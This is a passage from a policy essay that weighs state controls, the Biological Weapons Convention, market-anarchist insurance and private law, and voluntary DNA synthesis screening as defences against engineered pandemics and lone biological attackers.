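Dangerous germs have no comparable chokepoint. Many live in soil, animals or sick people, and hospitals and vaccine makers need samples. Governments can license the laboratories that keep these germs, but they can't count them as they count bars of uranium, because germs multiply.

American licensing of dangerous germs began with a 1995 case. Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a private collection that supplied scientists. The staff sent them, but became suspicious when he phoned to complain about the slow delivery. The police found the vials in his car. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the laboratory credentials he had claimed, and he received probation. Congress then regulated transfers of dangerous germs, and after the anthrax letters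 of 2001 it also required laboratories to register before possessing them. The FBI now checks the background of everyone with access.

These rules probably stop people like Harris. They don't stop someone who collects a germ from nature, and they cover only listed germs, which may not include a newly engineered one. They also depend on judging correctly whom to trust, which the army failed to do if the FBI was right about Ivins.

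Criminal law lets the police act before anyone is hurt. Japan's police lacked that power against Aum because making sarin was then legal. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all states to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution reduces the number of countries where such work is legal, but it cannot give poor countries trained investigators.

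The police have stopped some plots in time. Two Chicago students, aged 18 and 19, founded RISE, the American group that hoped to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the earth. Two of their recruits went to the authorities, and the police arrested the students in January 1972. In a later case, a foreign intelligence service noticed that a Tunisian man in Cologne had bought ingredients online for ricin, a plant poison. German police arrested him in June 2018, by which time he had made a small amount, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

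None of these people was likely to kill millions. Water treatment would probably have defeated RISE's plan to poison drinking water with bacteria, and ricin does not spread from person to person. The cases are more useful as evidence of how plots come to light. In Chicago, frightened recruits raised the alarm, and in Harris's case a supplier's staff did. A government noticed first only in Cologne. In all three cases, though, the arrests required police with legal powers. A lone attacker who confided in nobody and bought nothing unusual would have given none of these warnings.

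### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling germs and toxins for non-peaceful purposes, or equipment for using them as weapons. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, counted 184 members in 2022. Members must enforce the ban on their own territory, so it covers private groups as well as armies. But no one inspects members to check that they comply. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

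The ban on biological weapons is hard to verify partly because it depends on purpose. A government may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, conclude that inspectors cannot rely on counting stocks as they do with nuclear material. A permitted sample can quickly be grown into enough for a weapon, and the owner can destroy it before an inspector arrives.

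Inspections would still be of some use, because inspectors who can't count germs can notice when a building doesn't fit its stated purpose. After the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected, American and British experts toured several Soviet institutes in 1991 and saw chambers for testing explosions and clouds of germs, which a vaccine maker does not need.

The other reason is political. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory when diplomats negotiated the treaty, and the United States had already given up biological weapons and saw little military use for them. Members spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence.

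In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group that decides by consensus. According to Littlewood and Lentzos, the United States, Britain and the European Union prefer small steps, while China, Iran and Russia are the strongest advocates of a single binding treaty, even though the US State Department accuses or suspects all three of violations. But China, Iran and Russia may not want strict inspections. Iran's main concern is sanctions on technology, and Russia proposes the counting methods that Littlewood and Lentzos think cannot work.

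The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) would not create inspections either. It recommends another working group to develop verification measures and report to the review conference after next, which is due in 2032 according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft would also increase the convention's permanent staff from four to seven, compared with about 2,500 employees at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

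Delegates have revised the draft several times since. On 21 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, they accepted a Dutch compromise under which the new group would discuss banned activities, germs and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment. By the end of that session they had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text formally or informally, though no paragraph binds any member until all members accept the whole text. They still disagreed about whether verification could be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a deep dispute over export controls between members that want easier access to biotechnology and members that insist on their right to refuse sales.

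The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. If it succeeds, governments would agree to discuss inspections for several more years. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons rarer than people had feared. This is plausible because a ban makes it harder for a general or a scientist to propose such a programme openly. But the Soviet Union, the convention's most important member, broke it on a vast scale for nearly twenty years, and many armies may have had no use for a weapon that can infect their own soldiers.

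### Smallpox

Governments also eliminated smallpox from nature, after it had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign, smallpox still infected at least ten million people a year. An American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, even though it and the United States were aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

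Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, its rash was easy to recognise, and a single vaccination gave long protection. The campaign was also cheap, costing about $300 million over more than a decade. The United States alone was spending around $150 million a year on routine vaccination, which it could stop once the disease was gone. Every government gained from eradication, including those that paid for other countries' vaccines.

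Most people accepted vaccination willingly, but in parts of South Asia some teams forced their way into homes and vaccinated people who resisted. It is unclear how much this contributed, but the teams treated vaccination as a weakest-link problem, since the disease could spread from the last unprotected village.

Smallpox survived in laboratories. In 1978 it escaped from one at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked upstairs. Official stocks now remain only in Atlanta and near Novosibirsk. The end of routine vaccination made the virus a more dangerous weapon, because most people born since have no immunity. Even so, the eradication campaign has saved far more lives than an attack with a stolen sample is likely to take.

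### Where guarding has worked

Governments have done best when the weapons or materials were scarce and they had their own reasons to guard them. A government that loses a warhead may become its target, and Russia earned billions of dollars by selling its diluted uranium. Biological weapons programs have little material that inspectors can count, and governments have an interest in keeping inspectors out of their own laboratories. Governments readily agree that private groups must not have these weapons, but find it much harder to agree on checks that also apply to themselves.

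Safeguards that depend on governments' self-interest are also unreliable, because they can weaken even when the danger hasn't changed. Russia needed American money less in 2014 than in 1994, and when relations soured it gave up American help in securing its nuclear material, although terrorists with stolen uranium would have threatened both countries.

The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that states can guard nuclear material, but weak evidence that they could cope with the attacker Bostrom and Huemer imagine. Their case for a state is strongest when a weapon needs no scarce material. Fences and inventories don't work against such weapons, so states would have to rely on ordinary detective work. Tips from recruits and suppliers might well stop most plots, but stopping most would not be enough if a million people were able to attack.

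None of this required a world government. Rival states secured bomb material and eradicated smallpox through treaties, payments and shared interests, which counts against the claim that only a world authority can deal with dangers that cross borders. Both tasks allowed for some delay and some mistakes, though. Health workers could return to a village they had missed, and police recovered the uranium from Podolsk before anyone had bought it, but there might be no second chance to stop a contagious weapon.

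## Whether private law, insurance and liability could replace the state

Rival governments secured bomb material and eradicated smallpox with no authority above them. Market anarchists think private firms could also protect people from one another without a higher authority. In the system Huemer favours in Cato Unbound's *Some Further Unaddressed Points* (2013), people would choose and pay their own protection agency and arbitration firm.

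### Contracts, arbitrators and insurers

In *Chaos Theory*, the economist Robert Murphy (2010) describes how private law might deal with dangerous people, starting with contracts. Anyone who took a job or entered a shopping centre would agree not to steal or kill, and would accept an arbitrator to decide whether they had. An arbitrator who took bribes would lose business, because workers and shoppers would avoid the firms that used him.

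Most murderers could not pay the damages they owed, so an insurance company would guarantee payment. Suppose a client has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody in the next year and the damages for a death are $10 million. The insurer would break even on a premium of about $10 a year. A violent record would raise the premium, and a person nobody would insure would have trouble getting a job or a loan, or even entering many neighbourhoods. Insurers might still cover a serial killer who agreed to live in a secure building, and they would check the locks carefully because they would owe the damages if he escaped and killed again.

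Under private law, property owners would require anyone who enters to consent to arrest, so detectives could seize a wanted person almost anywhere. In *Libertarian Law and Military Defense*, Murphy (2017) separates judging from enforcement. A theft victim first gets a ruling from a judge, then hires one of several enforcement firms. The firm's staff want to see the ruling before they enter anyone's property, because the neighbours might otherwise treat them as criminals.

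Insurers would also ask what weapons a client keeps at home. In *Chaos Theory*, Murphy expects the owner of a bazooka to pay a high premium, and thinks that for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons "probably no policy would be offered". He expects airline insurers to send trained inspectors and demand maintenance records, because they would have to pay for a crash. Laboratory insurers could do the same, and might have a better motive than a government agency, which Murphy says can expect more money after a disaster. The American biodefence budget gives him some support, since it grew several times over after the anthrax letters, even though the FBI traced the letters to an army laboratory.

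### A pathogen in the basement

Suppose a man is growing a contagious pathogen in the basement of a house he owns outright. He has no criminal record, has told nobody, and intends to release it.

His insurer probably won't find out, because a premium of $10 a year does not pay for a search of anyone's basement and the insurer has no particular reason to suspect him. The police of an ordinary state would have the same trouble, so this is not an argument for a state.

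If the insurer does find out and cancels his policy, he loses his job and shops turn him away. That prospect would deter most people, but he still has the pathogen. Unless the contract says otherwise, cancelling the policy also ends the insurer's liability for whatever he does next, so the company loses its financial interest in him just when he is most dangerous.

Someone therefore has to enter the house. Murphy's detectives pursue an uninsured person who has already committed a serious crime, and they rely on the consent he gave when he entered somebody else's property. The man in the basement is on his own property and has given no such consent. Market anarchists could partly close this gap with covenants, under which a housing association might sell homes only to people who accept a search whenever a judge orders one. Other residents would have good reason to want that rule. But a contagious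 pathogen could spread as easily from a farm as from a suburb, and stopping a farmer who belongs to no association legally requires a rule that binds people who never agreed to it.

### Weapons that nobody may own

Libertarian theory has a rule against mass-casualty weapons. In *War, Peace, and the State* (1963), Murray Rothbard, the economist who did most to create modern market anarchism, argues that violence is legitimate only against criminals. People can aim a bow or a rifle at a criminal alone, but they cannot do this with a nuclear weapon, and Rothbard puts germ warfare in the same class. He concludes that using such weapons, or threatening to, is a crime that nothing can justify.

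Walter Block and Matthew Block extend this to ownership in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (2000). Their test is whether a weapon can be used without harming innocent people. Anyone may own a weapon that passes, and nobody may own one that fails. Whether a weapon passes depends on how crowded the place is. If a thousand people lived evenly spread over Jupiter, each could reasonably keep an atomic bomb in the basement, but in a world as packed as a full telephone booth, even pistols would be illegal. A contagious pathogen fails the test almost everywhere on Earth, because infected people can carry it from an empty place to a crowded one.

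It is harder to explain why merely having the weapon is a wrong. Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* compares a nuclear arsenal to a gun that a robber points at someone without firing. The comparison is reasonable for governments, which want their enemies to know about their missiles, but a man who keeps his pathogen secret is not yet coercing anybody with it. In *Dad's Nuke*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2004), a reader suggested that owning a nuclear weapon is like brandishing it at everyone within its blast radius, though he was not sure he believed this. His version also covers secret weapons, but it comes close to treating any grave risk as a threat, which would let neighbours object to many useful things.

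The Blocks recognize that an accident at a nuclear power station or a virus laboratory could also harm any number of bystanders, but they would allow both facilities because neither is a weapon. To decide what counts as a weapon, they ask what a reasonable person would think, and they give more weight to the people in danger than to the owner. They would let a stranger shoot an actor who, while rehearsing a part, runs at him with a rubber knife, shouting "Kill!" Their theory therefore permits a market anarchist to use force before anyone is hurt.

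But everyone can see a man with a knife, whereas the man in the basement can say that he is studying vaccines, and his equipment may look much the same either way. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty, because whether it bans an activity depends on the purpose. The Blocks also quote Rothbard's view that people should do nothing when it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, and that accusers must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. By that standard the neighbours may seize the pathogen once they have proof, but it is doubtful whether they may search the house for that proof. American judges can authorise a search on much weaker evidence. Private judges could also adopt a lower standard, but their searchers would then sometimes break into the homes of innocent people who had never consented, which is what Rothbard wanted to prevent.

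The Blocks also consider a bomb whose trigger is kept a mile, a hundred yards or ten feet from the rest of it. They find no exact distance at which it becomes illegal and again leave the matter to the reasonable person. They call it absurd to outlaw stockpiles of the ingredients, among which they list uranium. Yet governments have kept nuclear bombs away from private groups by controlling the ingredients. Protecting the owner of the ingredients until he has nearly assembled the weapon would mean giving up one of the few safeguards known to work.

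The Blocks also do not explain who would enforce the ban. Presumably judges and enforcement firms like Murphy's would, but market anarchists disagree about how freely such firms could strike first. The economist Joseph Newhard (2017), in *Minimum Deterrence as a Vulnerability in the Market Provision of National Defense*, argues that a strict rule against starting violence would leave an anarchist society easy to invade, because it rules out some pre-emptive attacks and any harm to bystanders. He advises anarchists not to apply the rule to people outside their defence network. Murphy replies that independent judges cannot suspend a principle for one group. If they ignored it for foreigners, they might also ignore it for criminals at home, and let the police threaten to kill the families of terrorists who had planted bombs.

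Murphy proposes a way round the problem. A hostile government usually has victims who will never collect what it owes them. Defence firms could buy those claims cheaply and set them against the damages they would owe for striking first. But this works only if the attacker has already wronged somebody, and the man in the basement may have no earlier victims.

### Neighbours instead of police

Left-wing anarchists tend to put less trust in insurers and more in the habits of a free community. In *The Incoherence and Unsurvivability of Non-Anarchist Transhumanism* (2015), the anarchist writer William Gillis starts from almost the same premises as Huemer. He argues that attack gets easier as technology advances, because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to block them all. He expects that a hobbyist in a Seattle garage will one day be able to make a disease worse than anything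 in nature.

Gillis reaches the opposite conclusion from Huemer. To stop that hobbyist, a government would have to watch every machine and everyone who understood it, which would take "an authoritarianism so complete it would make Hitler and Stalin salivate". Anarchists have spent two centuries learning to settle disputes as if everyone involved had a veto. Gillis thinks that if technology gives everyone a real veto, people will survive only by adopting the anarchists' habits.

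Part of this is overstated, since democracies guard their uranium without becoming totalitarian. Gillis has a stronger argument if the weapon needs only common materials. But even if a police state would be intolerable, it does not follow that anarchist habits would stop the hobbyist, and possibly nothing would.

Gillis (2020), in *Anarchism and Pandemics*, is more specific about how a community might protect itself. Anarchists would work together to watch dangerous people and warn others about them, instead of imprisoning them. An old woman shouting from her kitchen window that she knows a man's mother may do more to keep him indoors during an epidemic than a police patrol. The idea has some support, since tips from recruits and suppliers have exposed real plots, though the police still had to make the arrests.

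Gillis admits that a state may solve some problems faster than a free society. Gillis also argues that many people are selfish, that abolishing the state would not change this, and that force might be justified to keep likely carriers of a disease out of crowded places. This seems to go further than Rothbard's standard of proof would allow, because such people are only likely to infect others. The essay does not say who would decide to use this force, only that it would look unlike the violence of a state. *Anarchism in Crisis*, from the Center for a Stateless Society, asks who would order a quarantine and who would enforce it. It suggests that a more realistic option is for people to protect themselves by refusing to associate with others. That might slow an epidemic, but it would not stop anyone from starting one.

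Gillis (2019) argues in *Anti-State Responses to Terrorism* that volunteers can defeat violent groups, and credits anti-authoritarian fighters with the collapse of the Islamic State. Kurdish-led volunteers did much of the fighting in Syria, but American aircraft supported them, and the Iraqi army recaptured Mosul. So this is a better example of volunteers fighting alongside states than replacing them.

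Emmi Bevensee's essay *Longview Anarchism* (2017) relies on trust. Bevensee accepts that a single person with the right printer could devastate humanity, but adds that others could print antibodies. Game theorists have found that people learn to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly and need a good reputation. This is a good explanation of why most people with dangerous abilities would behave well, but an attacker who expects to die has no future dealings or reputation to protect. Bevensee acknowledges this problem, mentioning a small extremist group that wants to destroy humanity, but offers no way to stop such people beyond better cooperation among everyone else.

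### A killer who cannot pay

A lawsuit would not deter a suicidal attacker either. Murphy admits that some criminals will ignore the incentives and have no insurer to pay their victims, but says this will happen under any legal system. That is a fair answer about ordinary murder, where a system can fail now and then and still be much better than its rivals, but it is a weak answer about mass-casualty weapons, because a single successful attack can kill so many people.

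The better argument for liability is that it would give the insurer, who does want to survive, a reason to reduce the risk. This argument is weaker when the damages exceed what the insurer can pay. Suppose a biologist has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. At Murphy's $10 million a death, the damages would be $10 trillion, and the expected cost would be $10 million a year. But an insurer with assets of $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and it would not spend more than this each year to remove the risk. The other 99.9 per cent of the expected harm would fall on people it could never compensate.

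Insurers can share large risks by insuring one another. Murphy quotes the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who thinks insurers' combined economic power would far exceed that of most governments. Even so, if a plague killed 1 per cent of humanity, many of the people entitled to claim for those deaths would also be dead, and the damages at Murphy's rate would be about $800 trillion, more than six times the world's annual output.

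Even so, liability might well prevent some accidents and keep suppliers alert, because a careless laboratory has a business to lose and $10,000 a year pays for a decent inspection. Governments do not handle liability well either. Since 1957, American law has capped what operators of nuclear power plants owe after an accident. But liability is weakest against someone working alone and in secret, which is the threat the case for a state is about.

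### Paying for everyone's safety

Like national defence, safety from pandemics is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for it. Newhard recalls that even the market anarchist David Friedman called defence "the hard problem". Friedman wrote in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that if he could find no voluntary way to keep foreign governments out, he would not try to abolish that last piece of the state.

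Murphy illustrates the problem with a society of ten million people whose insurers would owe a trillion dollars after an invasion. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, they must charge about $10,000 a person. Ace Insurance then spends $40 billion a year on defence, which cuts the risk to half a per cent. Its costs fall to $45 billion, or $4,500 a person, so it can charge $5,000 and make a profit. But a rival, Moocher Insurance, benefits from the same lower risk without paying for defence. Its costs are only $500 a person, so it can take Ace's customers, and then nobody pays for the defence.

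Murphy replies that a few large companies own most of the valuable property and have so much to lose that they would reach an agreement. Ace could make its low rate conditional on enough of them signing. He adds that defence firms could leave free riders unprotected, for example by escorting only the ships of paying customers. In a later article, he concedes that some insurers would pay too little, but he thinks the total would be more than enough to fend off an invasion.

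The second reply does not work for a pathogen, because preventing a plague protects people who didn't pay as well as those who did. (A firm could sell vaccines to its customers alone, but by then prevention has failed.) The first reply is better. Suppose one insurer covers a tenth of the population. It gets a tenth of the benefit of any preventive measure, so it will pay only for measures worth more than ten times their cost. A stateless society would therefore probably buy some protection against plagues, but less than its members would want.

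Huemer points out in his 2013 essay that governments may provide too much of a public good or too little. Voters who inform themselves and choose wise policies also benefit everyone else, so few voters make the effort. He is right that the ability to tax does not guarantee good spending. Governments also free ride on one another, since each gains from disease surveillance that its neighbours pay for.

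Safety from pandemics is also a weakest-link problem. Suppose 100 protection firms each have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attacker over some period, and they fail independently. The chance that none of them fails is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, each firm would have to be 99.99 per cent reliable.

This calculation does not by itself favour a monopoly. If one authority took over all the firms' customers and had the same chance of missing each attacker, it would fail just as often. Competition adds a risk, however, because an attacker can choose his firm. Murphy expects gun owners to leave an insurer whose staff fear guns for one whose staff don't, which he sees as a protection against unreasonable rules. But someone growing a pathogen can also look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions. Other firms could boycott that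 insurer's clients, which would hurt people who need jobs and shops but have little effect on an attacker who already has everything he needs at home.

States are open to the same objection. If each of 200 states had a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attacker, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 13 per cent. Attackers can also move to a country with weak or friendly rulers, as al-Qaeda did when it set up its laboratory in Afghanistan. A government can search and tax people without their consent, but no one has those powers over governments.

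### Nozick's dominant agency

The philosopher Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a state could grow out of private protection without anybody intending it or violating anyone's rights. He imagines people hiring protection agencies, which may fight when they disagree about a case. If one agency keeps losing, its customers leave. If the agencies are evenly matched, they agree to submit disputes to a common court. Either way, one agency or federation of agencies comes to dominate each territory.

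Some people remain independent and insist on punishing wrongdoers themselves. The dominant agency's clients don't want an unreliable stranger to punish them for something they may not have done, so the agency forbids it. Nozick thinks people may prohibit a dangerous activity if they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, they may keep a driver with epilepsy off the road, but if nearly everyone else drives, they owe him compensation. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them too. The agency then decides what force anyone may use in its territory and protects everyone there, which makes it a minimal state.

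Nozick's argument covers the farmer who has signed no contract. A dominant protection agency could ban dangerous pathogens for everyone, including non-clients. It might owe compensation to an honest biologist who could no longer work at home, but not to someone who wanted to start a plague.

Anarchists have two main replies to Nozick, both from 1977. Roy Childs argued that the dominant agency has no right to stop a competitor whose procedures are as reliable as its own. He said such competitors would appear and attract customers, and the minimal state would shrink until it was one agency among several again. Rothbard objected that no actual state began in Nozick's way, and that if people may prohibit whatever they think risky, they can prohibit almost anything. Murphy adds that insurers could not tax or shut out competitors, so they would have far less power than a state.

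Childs's reply shows that an effective safeguard need not be a single organisation. A dozen agencies could enforce the same ban on pathogens, and any of them could enter the farmer's barn with a ruling from a respected judge. But somebody has to decide whether a new agency is reliable enough to join them. If the existing agencies decide, and use force against those they reject, they share a monopoly that looks much like Weber's state. If nobody decides, a careless agency can open, and the ban will be weakest among its clients. Without taxes, the shared monopoly would still be freer than any existing state, so anarchists have some reason not to call it one. But it would differ little from a state in its power to coerce people who have not consented, which is the power that matters for preventing a plague.

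Huemer would probably accept much of this. In his 2013 essay he says that a corporation with a coercive monopoly "would just be a state", and that if anarchy proved disastrous, preventing that disaster would justify some minimal government. For an anarchist like Huemer, then, whether to keep a state depends on how dangerous the weapons become and how well the private arrangements work.

Governments already treat one another somewhat as Nozick's agency treats the independents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, compensates members that gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. But those members agreed to the bargain, and the treaty does not bind countries that never joined.

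## Voluntary screening, scientific restraint and physical defences

Private companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying, as a safeguard against engineered plagues. They began doing this more than twenty years ago, before any law required it. Their record is the closest thing to a trial of prevention without a central authority.

### How DNA makers came to check their orders

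A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Gene synthesis screening adds two checks. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous germs and toxins, and staff confirm who the customer is. If the sequence looks worrying, staff also confirm why the customer wants it. Experts must review many of the matches because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.

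*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how screening spread. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence, without a sample of the virus. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to screen orders, had agreed after the 2001 attacks to try out screening software. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* had a small piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be harmless, delivered to a house in London. That summer Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious customers. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

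In 2009 a group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required experts to review doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers then proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check. Critics said it would miss more, and within months the two firms withdrew it. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules were about as strict as the German code. The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it less demanding than their existing practice.

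Market anarchists can fairly cite this episode, because the firms' concern for their reputations kept the standard up when price competition might have dragged it down. But these companies were always within the reach of a state. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to make smallpox virus without permission, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. It defined the virus so broadly that DNA makers feared they might accidentally help someone commit the crime. The companies took their lists of dangerous germs largely from government regulations. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders of the first consortium also wanted to head off badly designed laws. Nobody knows how much the companies would have done without the threat of state action.

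### How well voluntary screening works

In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The consortium has long said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Both figures could be right, since a few large firms do much of the business and some small ones may screen without advertising it. But a small supplier would be enough for someone looking for a careless one.

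The published test results are more worrying than the number of participants. In one test cited by Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material they should have stopped. Twelve of the 13 consortium members failed, as did 24 of the 25 other firms, so membership made hardly any difference. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American think tank, notes that experts hotly debated the method of a 2025 study of this kind, but adds that several unpublished tests confirmed the general finding.

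These failures have had no known victims, and nobody is known to have made a weapon from synthetic DNA, so suppliers see little danger. If someone did make one, investigators would find it hard to trace the material to its seller. Screening mainly benefits people who are not the supplier's customers. The software is free, but checking a customer by hand costs about $14, and prices in the industry keep falling. (IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of a check to $1.18.) A firm that skips the checks can therefore charge less and deliver faster, and may also attract customers whom other firms would question.

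IFP nevertheless argues that screening can work even if some suppliers are careless. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. Similarly, if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, they risk an investigation with every order. In IFP's model, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP's target for 2030 is for 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, with 90 per cent of suppliers recognising dangerous orders in realistic tests. The philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio has the same target, which *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates.

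Unlike a car thief, a suicidal attacker may not care about prison, but an arrest would still end the attacker's plan, so the risk of being caught could deter both. Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate suppliers of microbes for fear of leaving a trail. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and each caught nine in ten dangerous orders, a supplier chosen at random would stop such an order only 72 per cent of the time. In the earlier illustration, defenders had to stop 90 per cent of attacks when 10,000 people were able to attack, and 99.9 per cent when a million were. Deterrence and police work would have to make up the difference.

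### From custom to law

In 2007 the biologist Drew Endy and others proposed that customers identify themselves and that researchers' institutions share responsibility for orders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Safeguarding Synthetics* (2007), a letter by the arms control specialist Alan Pearson, supports the plan but argues that it also needed laws and a means of enforcing them. Pearson asked who would hold customers and institutions accountable when there were no regulations to comply with. A US federal advisory board had recommended in December 2006 that researchers with federal money buy only from suppliers that screen, but the first version of such a rule came only in 2024. It relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied, and President Trump ordered its replacement before it took full effect.

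The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and use screening tools that a government standards institute has tested. New machines must refuse jobs that one of these tools has not approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

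The policy doesn't cover people who use their own money. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and an attacker is unlikely to seek any. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the standards institute would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves out machines already in use. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close the gap for people without federal funding, but none has passed. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every seller.

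The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require all sellers in the European Union to screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to be adopted in 2027 and put the maximum fine at 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

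Many of the companies that would have to obey these laws are asking for them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a June open letter calling for such laws. IFP reports that responsible suppliers have repeatedly asked governments to hold all suppliers to the same rules. According to the preamble to the November policy, careful firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

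A less flattering explanation is that large firms want rules their small rivals can't afford. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, finds the explanation largely unpersuasive because the industry is fragmented and cheap screening tools exist. Both motives are probably present, but free software makes the cynical explanation weaker here than in most industries. If the careful firms are telling the truth about their competitors, voluntary screening has the weakness that critics of private protection would predict.

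Buyers could supply some of the missing pressure. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for American research grants. The grant rule worked through purchasing power, and a large private foundation or an insurer could impose the same condition, though they couldn't bind a customer who needs neither their money nor their insurance. Voluntary agreements can also include companies from countries whose governments find it difficult to cooperate. The Chinese company BGI belongs to the consortium, though China has no national screening policy and trust between Beijing and Washington is low.

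The public case for a law seems strong even if the risk is small. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by making a pandemic less likely. That figure depends on guesses about the chance of an attack, but the law would add very little to state power. It would require sellers to check their customers, as banks already do, without searching anyone's home.

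### Scientists who stopped

Scientists can also keep a weapon from becoming possible by not doing the research. The standard example is Asilomar, a conference centre in California. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on several kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

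About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to end the pause for most experiments, with precautions matched to the danger. Risky experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside them, and the most dangerous had to wait. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. The National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

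Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to wait, at least for seven months and when few laboratories have the skills. It is weak evidence about attackers, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme whose scientists would use the new techniques to make germs more dangerous.

Some scientists are now urging restraint over mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would have the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary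 bacteria in check. They thought it was at least ten years away and recommended that nobody try to make one or fund the attempt. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work.

The warning led to conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee backed a worldwide moratorium the same year. These recommendations are not binding. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop, because mirror-image molecules on their own are harmless and might make long-lasting drugs.

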